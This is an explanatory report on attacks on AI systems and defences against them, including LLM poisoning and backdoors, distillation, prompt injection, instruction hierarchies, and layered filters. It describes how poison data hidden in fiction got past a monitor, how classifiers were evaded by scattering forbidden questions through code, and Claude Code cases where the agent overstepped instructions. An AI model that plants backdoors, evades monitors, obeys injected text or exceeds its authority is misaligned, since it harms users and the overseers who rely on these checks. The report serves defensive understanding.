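Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of a language model's training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to train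 the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. A plausible reason is that the clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on more of it does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger.

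In fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. This is the more worrying result for a company that fine-tunes on data from contractors or customers.

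These results don't show that 250 web pages can corrupt a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model, and the team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives the safety training that follows. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

Poisoning a document store is much simpler, since the attacker doesn't have to change the model. At the hypothetical manufacturer, an attacker could plant a page that gives false bank details for a supplier. The page has to match the questions employees ask and lead the model to use it in its answers. Unlike the poisoned documents in EchoLeak, it doesn't have to contain instructions. One page could be enough, because the model is given only a few passages at a time. Repair is also easier, because staff can delete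 a false page once they find it, while a poisoned model may need retraining.

### Poison that passes inspection

The obvious precaution is to screen training data for anything harmful. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this by telling Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers didn't intend. The data also had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

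The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor. An outsider would seldom get that chance, and Anthropic doesn't rely on screening alone. Still, the result shows that harmless-looking examples can add up to a harmful dataset, which is a problem for any screen that judges examples by their content.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They instructed a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael,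 and never otherwise.

More training on the poison didn't have this effect. Even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

The proposed explanation is that the name Michael and the task of listing numbers always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model could associate German with either. Training mostly associates it with the task, which has no effect when the user asks for a story. The clean lists contain the same task without German, so the model associates German with the name instead.

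German answers are harmless, and this version of the effect relies on a model passing a trait to a copy of itself. But Clarke and colleagues got similar results without this transfer, including in a small image classifier. They trained it on digits that had a white patch and were wrongly labelled "7". Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised its error rate on other patched digits from 10% to 61%. In another experiment, adding clean data to examples of a model gaming its tests raised the rate of misaligned answers when the trigger was present from 7% to 16%.

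A company could therefore buy a dataset, train a test model on it, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing the dataset with its own data. Testing the final mixture would be safer, but it still requires guessing the trigger. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. However, another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from poison alone when it had 100,000 examples.

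### Copying a model through its answers

Using queries to find the three weights of the simple fraud detector also produced a complete copy of it. Someone copying a language model can't realistically recover its billions of parameters this way, so they use distillation instead. They send the model a huge number of prompts, collect the answers, and train another model to imitate them. Developers routinely distill their own models, but distilling another company's model without permission is an attack.

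Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Because Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with other customers' requests.

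The total averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so a limit on each account would not have stopped this. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

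These figures come only from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and used the same announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic didn't measure how much the copying improved their models. OpenAI has made a similar accusation, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

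Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, and the attackers tried to get the full version, which is more useful for training a copy. Google says it detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributes the extraction attempts it has seen to private companies and researchers around the world, and reports seeing no direct attacks on its models by government-backed hacking groups.

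Distillation poses little risk to most companies that use these models, because the provider owns what is copied. But Google Threat Intelligence Group warns companies that offer their own specialised models, such as one tuned for financial analysis, to watch for it. A bank has another reason to worry about extraction, because attackers could use a copy of its fraud detector as an excellent stand-in for the original when planning transfer attacks.

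Queries can also expose the data a model learned from. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, often from the model's unusual confidence about it. In training-data extraction, a generative model reproduces passages it has memorised. Vassilev and colleagues note that encrypting the data during training doesn't prevent this, because the finished model can still reveal it. The risk matters most to a company that trains models on its customers' records.

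### Model files, libraries and connectors

An attacker may find it easier to tamper with something the company installs, such as a downloaded model file, than to attack the company's own model. Some file formats can contain program code, which runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Safer formats hold only the model's weights, but those can contain a backdoor from poisoned training, and a virus scanner won't find it.

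Libraries are third-party code that an AI application depends on. They usually run with the application's own permissions, so a malicious update can read its passwords and access keys without attacking the model. Attackers did this with LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to many providers' models. Vassilev and colleagues note that someone who controls the training code, including third-party libraries, can also use it to plant a backdoor.

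Tool connectors, which link an agent to services such as email or a payment system, combine both problems. A connector is ordinary software that often holds the keys to the service. It also gives the model a written description of each tool, and a malicious author can put instructions in that description. If the connector runs on somebody else's server, its owner can change the description later, even if the company checked it at installation.

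### Which of these attacks companies actually face

Ranked by the public evidence of real use against companies, the attacks come out roughly as follows.

| Attack | Evidence of real use | Mainly from laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evasion | Many attempts and a criminal case | Attacks that use gradients |
| 2. Extraction | Campaigns reported by model providers | Recovering a model's exact parameters |
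| 3. Supply chain | A few confirmed compromises | Backdoors hidden in model weights |
| 4. Poisoning | Few clear cases | The 250-document attack, diluted poison |
| 5. Recovery of training data | Little public evidence | Membership inference, extraction of memorised text |

Evasion has the broadest evidence of these attacks, but the methods have been crude. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that checks identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes and pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers identified 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 web pages that were hard for a commercial phishing detector to classify. The attackers had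 cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appeared to have used optimisation.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Attackers seem to have had little need for gradients so far, since simple tricks take less effort. A company should probably test its detector against those tricks before it pays for anything more elaborate.

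There may well be more extraction than evasion, but the evidence comes mostly from the providers themselves, and few other companies are targets. The supply-chain cases, such as the tampered release of Amazon's assistant Q, are fewer but better confirmed. They also have the widest reach, since one bad update can affect every company that installs it.

Poisoning's low position is the least certain. Its best-known real case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016, and that failure was obvious to everybody. But a well-made backdoor would stay hidden until somebody used the trigger, so the shortage of known cases is weaker evidence of safety for poisoning than for the other attacks.

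## Training a model to withstand attack

Including attacks in a model's training is one way to improve its resistance. A bank that trains its own fraud detector can do this itself. The manufacturer with the accounts assistant mostly can't, so it depends on how well the provider prepared the model for hostile text.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training takes the search used in evasion, for the change that makes the loss largest, and puts it inside the training process:

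minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, the average is over the training examples, and the other symbols are defined as in the evasion formula. Training alternates between two steps. First, the software attacks the current model to find the worst allowed change to each example, usually with projected gradient descent. Then it adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples, keeping their correct labels. Each adjustment changes the model, so the next round needs a new search.

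The three-input detector shows why this can reduce accuracy. An attacker who could change every input by 0.1 lowered a fraudulent payment's score from 0.60 to 0.44, below the blocking threshold of 0.5. The bank could catch that payment by lowering the threshold to 0.43, but it would then block every honest payment that scores between 0.43 and 0.5. Training can also reduce the weight on inputs that are easy to manipulate, but those inputs may help catch ordinary fraud.

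How much accuracy the model has to give up in training depends on which inputs the attacker can change. If fraudsters can't alter the first input, the lowest score they can reach is 0.52, and the bank already blocks the payment at that score. Training against changes to all three inputs would then reduce accuracy with no benefit.

Most of the evidence on adversarial training comes from images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by how well they classify images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. These were some of its results as of April 2026:

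| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, 2024 (the leader) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Training for provable robustness, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% |

The leading model is only about one percentage point less accurate on ordinary images than the undefended one. This gap understates how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to withstand attack, because the leading model is a larger network and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading model classifies 75.22% of ordinary images correctly and 42.66% under attack, according to RobustBench.

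Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe how they built the leading model on CIFAR-10. Training against the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing per step as normal training. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however much computing developers use. People also score about 90% on the attacked images, since roughly one in ten no longer looks like its original label. Reaching 90% would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, similarly found that extra computing improves adversarial training less than it does ordinary training.

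A fraud detector is usually far smaller than these networks, so a bank can probably afford the computing. Lost accuracy is a bigger problem. If a bank handles a million honest payments a day, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point blocks 10,000 more of them each day.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Accuracy under attack measures only how well a model did against the attacks testers tried. Certified robustness is a proof that no change to a given input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a proof, and it works with almost any classifier.

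The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise from a bell curve to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. An attacker who moves the input slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how far the vote can shift. The answer therefore can't change as long as the attacker stays within a distance R of the original input:

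R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the winning class, and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With noise of 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the radius would be only about 0.13. More noise increases the radius for the same probabilities, but it hides details the model needs, which tends to bring the probabilities closer together. The software must estimate the probabilities from samples, so it uses cautious bounds, and the guarantee holds with high confidence, such as 99.9%. Certifying one answer can take thousands of model runs.

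R limits the total change across all inputs, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a fraud detector measures payment amounts in thousands of dollars. A radius of 0.64 then covers a change of up to $640 in the amount if nothing else changes. A fraudster who splits a $20,000 transfer into twenty $1,000 transfers has changed the amount by 19 units, which the guarantee doesn't cover. It also makes little sense to add bell-curve noise to a country code or merchant type.

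Even within the radius, the proof shows only that the answer stays the same. If the detector wrongly approved the original payment, it will approve the altered ones too. Obtaining a guarantee can also reduce accuracy. The 2020 model in the table, which was certified by a different method, has a proof covering 32.24% of test images but gets fewer than half of ordinary images right.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

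Nobody has a good equivalent of the limit on δ for text. The person sending the manufacturer an invoice can write whatever they like, and changing one word can matter more than changing a hundred. Developers therefore train language models to treat text differently depending on its source.

In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources a model takes instructions from. They made synthetic examples in which instructions from different levels conflicted, and trained GPT-3.5 on them, first with examples of correct answers and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Willison points out in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that the model was not meant to refuse every instruction in untrusted text, because some are harmless. For example, the assistant should follow a supplier's request to quote an invoice number with the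 payment, because that fits the company's task, but not a request to pay a new account and hide the change.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced a new training dataset, IH-Challenge. It ranks system rules highest, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and text from tools. The 2024 version had three levels. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, simple Python scripts now check the answers instead of language-model judges, which make mistakes.

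Fine-tuning GPT-5-Mini on this dataset, with new attacks generated during training, raised its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Some of the tests used kinds of conflict that weren't in the training data, and some used attacks written by people, so the model had learned more than a list of phrases to ignore. But it still fails in many cases, and Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, say that leading models often violate the ranking.

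Adding levels to an instruction hierarchy doesn't necessarily help. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five levels and treated violations near the top as more serious. Neither this method nor three-level training was clearly better, because choosing between them meant a trade-off between general and specialised performance.

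### Marking the data fields

StruQ, a method from the University of California, Berkeley, makes the boundary between instructions and data more explicit. Software puts the company's instruction in one field and the invoice in another, separated by special markers. It also deletes any copies of those markers from the invoice so that an attacker can't fake the boundary. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples that include planted instructions in the data field, and the correct answer always responds to the real instruction.

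SecAlign, from researchers at Berkeley and Meta, pairs each training input with two answers, one that follows the company's instruction and one that follows the planted instruction. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to produce.

The deletion of fake markers works like ordinary software, but the model's preference for the instruction field is only a learned tendency. The approach is therefore only somewhat like the parameterised query that fixed SQL injection. Researchers later broke both methods with attacks designed for them.

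### Training against an automated attacker

Fixed training examples go out of date as attackers change their methods. Providers have therefore built automated attackers that keep searching for weaknesses in the current model, much like the first step of adversarial training. Unlike that step, this search has no defined set of allowed changes, so it can find a bad input but can't establish that it is the worst one.

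In 2025, Google DeepMind described how its researchers built several automated attackers that repeatedly revised an injection according to how Gemini responded. One used a tree search, which expands the most promising versions and drops the rest. Another paired a program that proposed attacks with one that scored them. The team fine-tuned Gemini on such attacks, then attacked Gemini 2.5 again with methods that could adapt to it. They also tested the training in combination with other defences.

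Gemini 2.5 Pro still did badly in a later public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models through material the models read. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, 8.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, 0.5%. Google's training may have lowered Gemini's rate, but it clearly left many weaknesses.

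The competition counted an attack only if the agent both did something harmful and hid it from the user, so the rate for harmful actions alone was probably higher. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and staff from US and British government institutes helped write the competition's paper, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026).

Google has since made the process more systematic. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a catalogue of attacks found by employees, automated tools and outside researchers. Google generates variants of each attack and uses synthetic data and new attack patterns to train Gemini to ignore embedded commands. Gavish says this has reduced successful attacks without making the model less efficient at routine work, but gives no rates.

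Later results are much better. On Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and never against the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). Those rates aren't directly comparable with the 8.5% from the competition, where people were trying to beat each model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi calls Argon's resistance to injection "world class" but complains that Google's safety report changes which older model it compares Argon with so that Argon always wins.

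OpenAI's Atlas browser has an agent that can click and type on websites where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to succeed against this agent. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts what the agent would do and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before choosing its final attack. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

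Rewarding the final result makes it possible to train for long attacks. Some attacks OpenAI found took the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf.

OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that worked, prioritizing those it still failed to resist. By 22 December 2025, OpenAI had released a model trained this way to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. But OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. The automated attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports, which is good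 evidence for the method but also suggests that another search would find more.

### Whether stronger models resist better

More capable models are plausibly harder to deceive. A model that understands the accounts department's work might recognise that a request for salary records does not belong in an invoice, even if it has never seen that trick. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person. Google's recent results and the gains across versions of Claude fit this expectation.

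Providers usually improve a model's general ability and its injection training at the same time, so a falling attack success rate doesn't show which was responsible. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the most capable models of 2025 and still came last of the 13. A more capable model is also better at carrying out an injected instruction if it accepts one.

Training seems to generalise to some new kinds of attack, though nobody can say in advance which ones. GPT-5-Mini, for example, improved on conflicts it hadn't trained on. Sceptics who object that training covers only the kinds of attack it includes are therefore probably too pessimistic about success rates. They are right that training provides no guarantee, since StruQ and SecAlign were both later broken.

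A lower success rate still helps, because attackers need more attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 12 on average at a success rate of 8.5% and 200 at 0.5%. Two hundred attempts may be too many for someone who has to open a new account each time, but they take very little effort for someone sending emails.

### What a company can do with a model it buys

The manufacturer's easiest improvement is to choose a different model. Attack success rates in the competition differed between models by a factor of 17, a bigger difference than most companies could make by rewriting a system prompt. The cheapest model may be a false economy, because small models did much worse in the web-page tests by Khodayari and colleagues. The best-scoring model may not be available. Google initially limited Gemini 4 Carbon to a subset of cyber defenders.

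The manufacturer should use published rates only to choose a shortlist. It should then test each model on the shortlist with the company's own invoices, system prompt and tools. The tests should include enough harmless documents to show whether the model also ignores legitimate requests, since an assistant that resists every attack by ignoring everything suppliers write would be useless.

Fine-tuning makes sense if a model repeatedly fails on one type of document. If that type is invoices, for example, the company could plant instructions in some old ones and train the model to give the answer that would be correct for the clean version. Some invoices should contain ordinary requests, such as a request to quote a payment reference, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore everything suppliers ask. The company should keep some kinds of attack out of the training data and use them for testing.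 Fine-tuning can weaken the provider's safety training even if the new data is harmless, so the company has to repeat its other safety tests afterwards.

A company that runs a downloaded model can also use V-Steer, a method developed by Zeng and Lee's team that requires no training. It finds the parts of the model where lower-priority text has too much influence, then strengthens the stored signals from the system prompt and weakens those from the conflicting text. In controlled tests on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, it raised compliance with the higher-priority instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%. Customers of a hosted model can't use V-Steer because they don't have access to the model's internal calculations.

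Whichever model it chooses, the company should rerun the same tests whenever the provider changes the version. A new version may resist attacks better on average but fail on an invoice format that the old one handled correctly. Some providers let the company stay on a fixed version until the new one passes, but they eventually retire old versions and may update a finished product for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with Atlas. The company should also rerun the tests when the system prompt or connected tools change, because these changes alter the text the model reads and what it can do.

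## Filters that screen inputs and outputs

A company that can't retrain the model it buys can still use filters to check what goes into the model and what comes out. Some filters come with the provider's product, and the company can add others.

### One invoice through a filtered system

If an invoice with a planted instruction to pay a new bank account reaches the manufacturer's accounts assistant, a fully filtered system could stop the attack at any of five stages.

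| Stage | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and marking | The invoice | Delete hidden text, mark the rest as outside material |
| Input classifier | The invoice, sometimes with the employee's request | Drop the invoice, hold it for a person or attach a warning |
| Model | Everything | Ignore the planted instruction |
| Output classifier | The answer, ideally with the request | Cut the answer off or hand the request to another model |
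| Action check | The proposed payment and the employee's request | Block the payment or ask a person |

An input classifier may recognise an instruction planted in an invoice, but it can't predict how the model will respond to it. A check on the model's actions can flag an unfamiliar bank account without processing the invoice. An output classifier is most useful when the answer itself is harmful, as in a jailbreak or a leak. The EchoLeak attack bypassed both input and output filters.

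### Marking untrusted text

Cleaning removes text that a human reader would never see. It should happen before software reduces a page to plain text, while the hidden parts are still recognisable.

Marking the text that remains is called spotlighting. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so that every word is marked. Encoding converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read. In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text.

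Without a defence, attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded more than half the time when it was summarising documents. Delimiters cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking didn't reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at its tasks, but GPT-4 could still handle the encoded text.

Those models date from 2023, and every attack in the test was a variation on a crude demand that the model reply with a particular word, so the results are weak evidence of how the defense would handle an injection that reads like a colleague's email. Google tried a version of the defense that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of trigger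 phrases, a shallower effect than teaching the model where text came from.

### Small detectors

The input classifier that needs the least computing power is a small language model trained on injections and harmless text. It scores each input, and the company blocks anything above a threshold. The eBay study *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) timed Meta's Prompt Guard 2 at about 45 milliseconds per input, which is fast enough to run on everything.

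Detectors vary widely in accuracy. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 detectors on the text that tools return in two simulated agent environments. To get text that was certainly harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task with no attacker present. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged anywhere from none of this text to over 90% of it. One detector, PIGuard, gave a score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change. Another flagged 30% of the outputs in one environment, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks because a task usually involves several outputs.

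How well a detector catches injections seems to depend heavily on the kind of document it trained on. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text, PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA, a common benchmark, but only 2% of those in the agent environment AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples. The data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in the other agent environment, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those no more often than the other nine. The detector that did best in both agent environments, from Horizon-Labs, had trained on tool outputs with instructions planted in them. It caught 82% and 100% of the injections in those environments, but only 38% of those in BIPIA.

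Detectors are less reliable on long documents. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on papers, CVs and emails. Five of them gave nearly all the papers the same verdict, whether or not the paper contained an injection. Prompt Guard 2, which flagged almost none of Liu's harmless tool outputs, flagged 95% of the clean emails. Raising the threshold does not always fix this, because some false alarms receive high scores. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), two detectors trained on injections wrongly flagged 38% and 47% of harmless text that resembled an attack, and roughly a third of those false alarms scored above 0.9.

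### A language model as judge

A larger language model can answer a question about the document, such as whether it is meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't request. In the eBay study, GPT-5.5 missed 17% of attacks at the default threshold, while the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 93%. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 13% of harmless inputs, compared with 10% for Prompt Guard 2. But GPT-5.5 took 3.9 seconds on average, nearly 90 times as long as Prompt Guard 2.

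One compromise is to send the judge only the doubtful cases. Lan and colleagues found that to keep the whole system from missing more than 1% of attacks, they had to send the judge more than 91% of inputs, and the system then blocked over 40% of harmless ones. These figures come from a harsh test in which attacks made up 88% of the inputs. The researchers had also set the judge to miss almost nothing, which made it flag 98.6% of harmless text during calibration. Still, a company that sends the judge most of its doubtful cases also takes on the judge's errors.

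A judge also tends to catch only the attacks its question covers. Liu asked judges about unwanted actions, and one caught more than 60% of injections that targeted code but 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's question. Because the judge reads the attacker's text, the attacker can address it directly, as writers of malicious scripts did with Cloudflare's AI reviewers.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

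Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to block jailbreaks, especially requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains, the developers write rules describing what is allowed and what isn't, generate synthetic examples from them, and train classifiers on those examples. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and retrain. The original system had one classifier for the user's request and another that read the answer as the model wrote it. It used 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

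*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that design. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through harmless-looking code and have the model reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model answer with riddles and replacement names that looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but used 50% more compute than the original pair.

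To save money, they put a much cheaper check in front. A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The software averages scores across neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer. The model has already calculated its activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model, the probe needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

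In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The decision on that portion then depends on the outputs of both the probe and the classifier.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
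| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is impressive, but the fall in refusals is less so. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The evidence for the security gain rests on very few jailbreaks. Red-teamers found one serious jailbreak of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have been expected to find three or four, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none.

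Like V-Steer, a probe needs access to the model's internals, so only the provider can use one on a hosted model.

### Checking the action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an optional mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, that replaces most requests for human approval with two filters. The first scans whatever the agent's tools return and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection. The second is a classifier that decides whether the user authorised a risky action before the agent carries it out. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools returned, so injected text and a deceived agent's explanations can't directly influence its decision.

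A fast version of the action classifier checks every risky command, and a slower one reasons about those the fast version flags. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

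### A million documents a day

Researchers often quote a detector's catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is high when attacks are rare. If a large company screens a million documents a day, ten of them malicious, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents will, on average, flag about 10,000 harmless documents a day and nine or ten malicious ones.

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

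false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If a clerk needs two minutes to check each alarm, the company needs about 42 clerks working full days to find nine or ten attacks. Half of the alarms would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless document in 100,000.

If the manufacturer receives 1,000 documents a day, it would get ten false alarms, which is manageable. But with the same proportion of attacks, a true alarm would come only about once every hundred days, and by then the clerk may be clearing alarms without reading them. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 93% of the permission requests they saw, and suspects that many had stopped paying attention.

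This is why a fast filter followed by a slower judge makes sense. At 3.9 seconds per document, the judge would take about 11 hours to check the 10,000 flagged documents, which the company can split across many simultaneous calls, and 45 days to check the full million. But the judge can't catch attacks that the first filter missed, and it will wrongly clear some that the filter caught.

### When two filters miss the same attack

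If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and a document has to get past both, it is tempting to multiply and say that together they miss 1%. This is correct only if their failures are independent. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and the pair still misses 10%. In general, for two filters that each miss 10%,

share missed by both = 1% + φ × 9%

where φ is the correlation between their failures, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical.

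*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an earlier test of seven layered defences against jailbreaks. φ was positive in all fifteen pairs that the test could measure, ranging from 0.30 to 0.75. In the example, those values would mean missing 3.7% to 7.8% of attacks instead of 1%. Most of the correlation arose because some requests were hard for every layer. This does little to reduce the risk to a defender, since an attacker will keep the requests that work.

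*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) found the same problem in a complete system. Attacks on six layers working together succeeded 57% of the time, compared with the 47% predicted from results for the separate layers. False alarms also add up, and a seven-layer version refused 83% of harmless prompts.

Filters that look at different evidence should share fewer failures. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

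### Claude Opus 5 with and without filters

Anthropic tested auto mode on an agent that operates a web browser, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). The test had 129 scenarios containing injections by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts at each.

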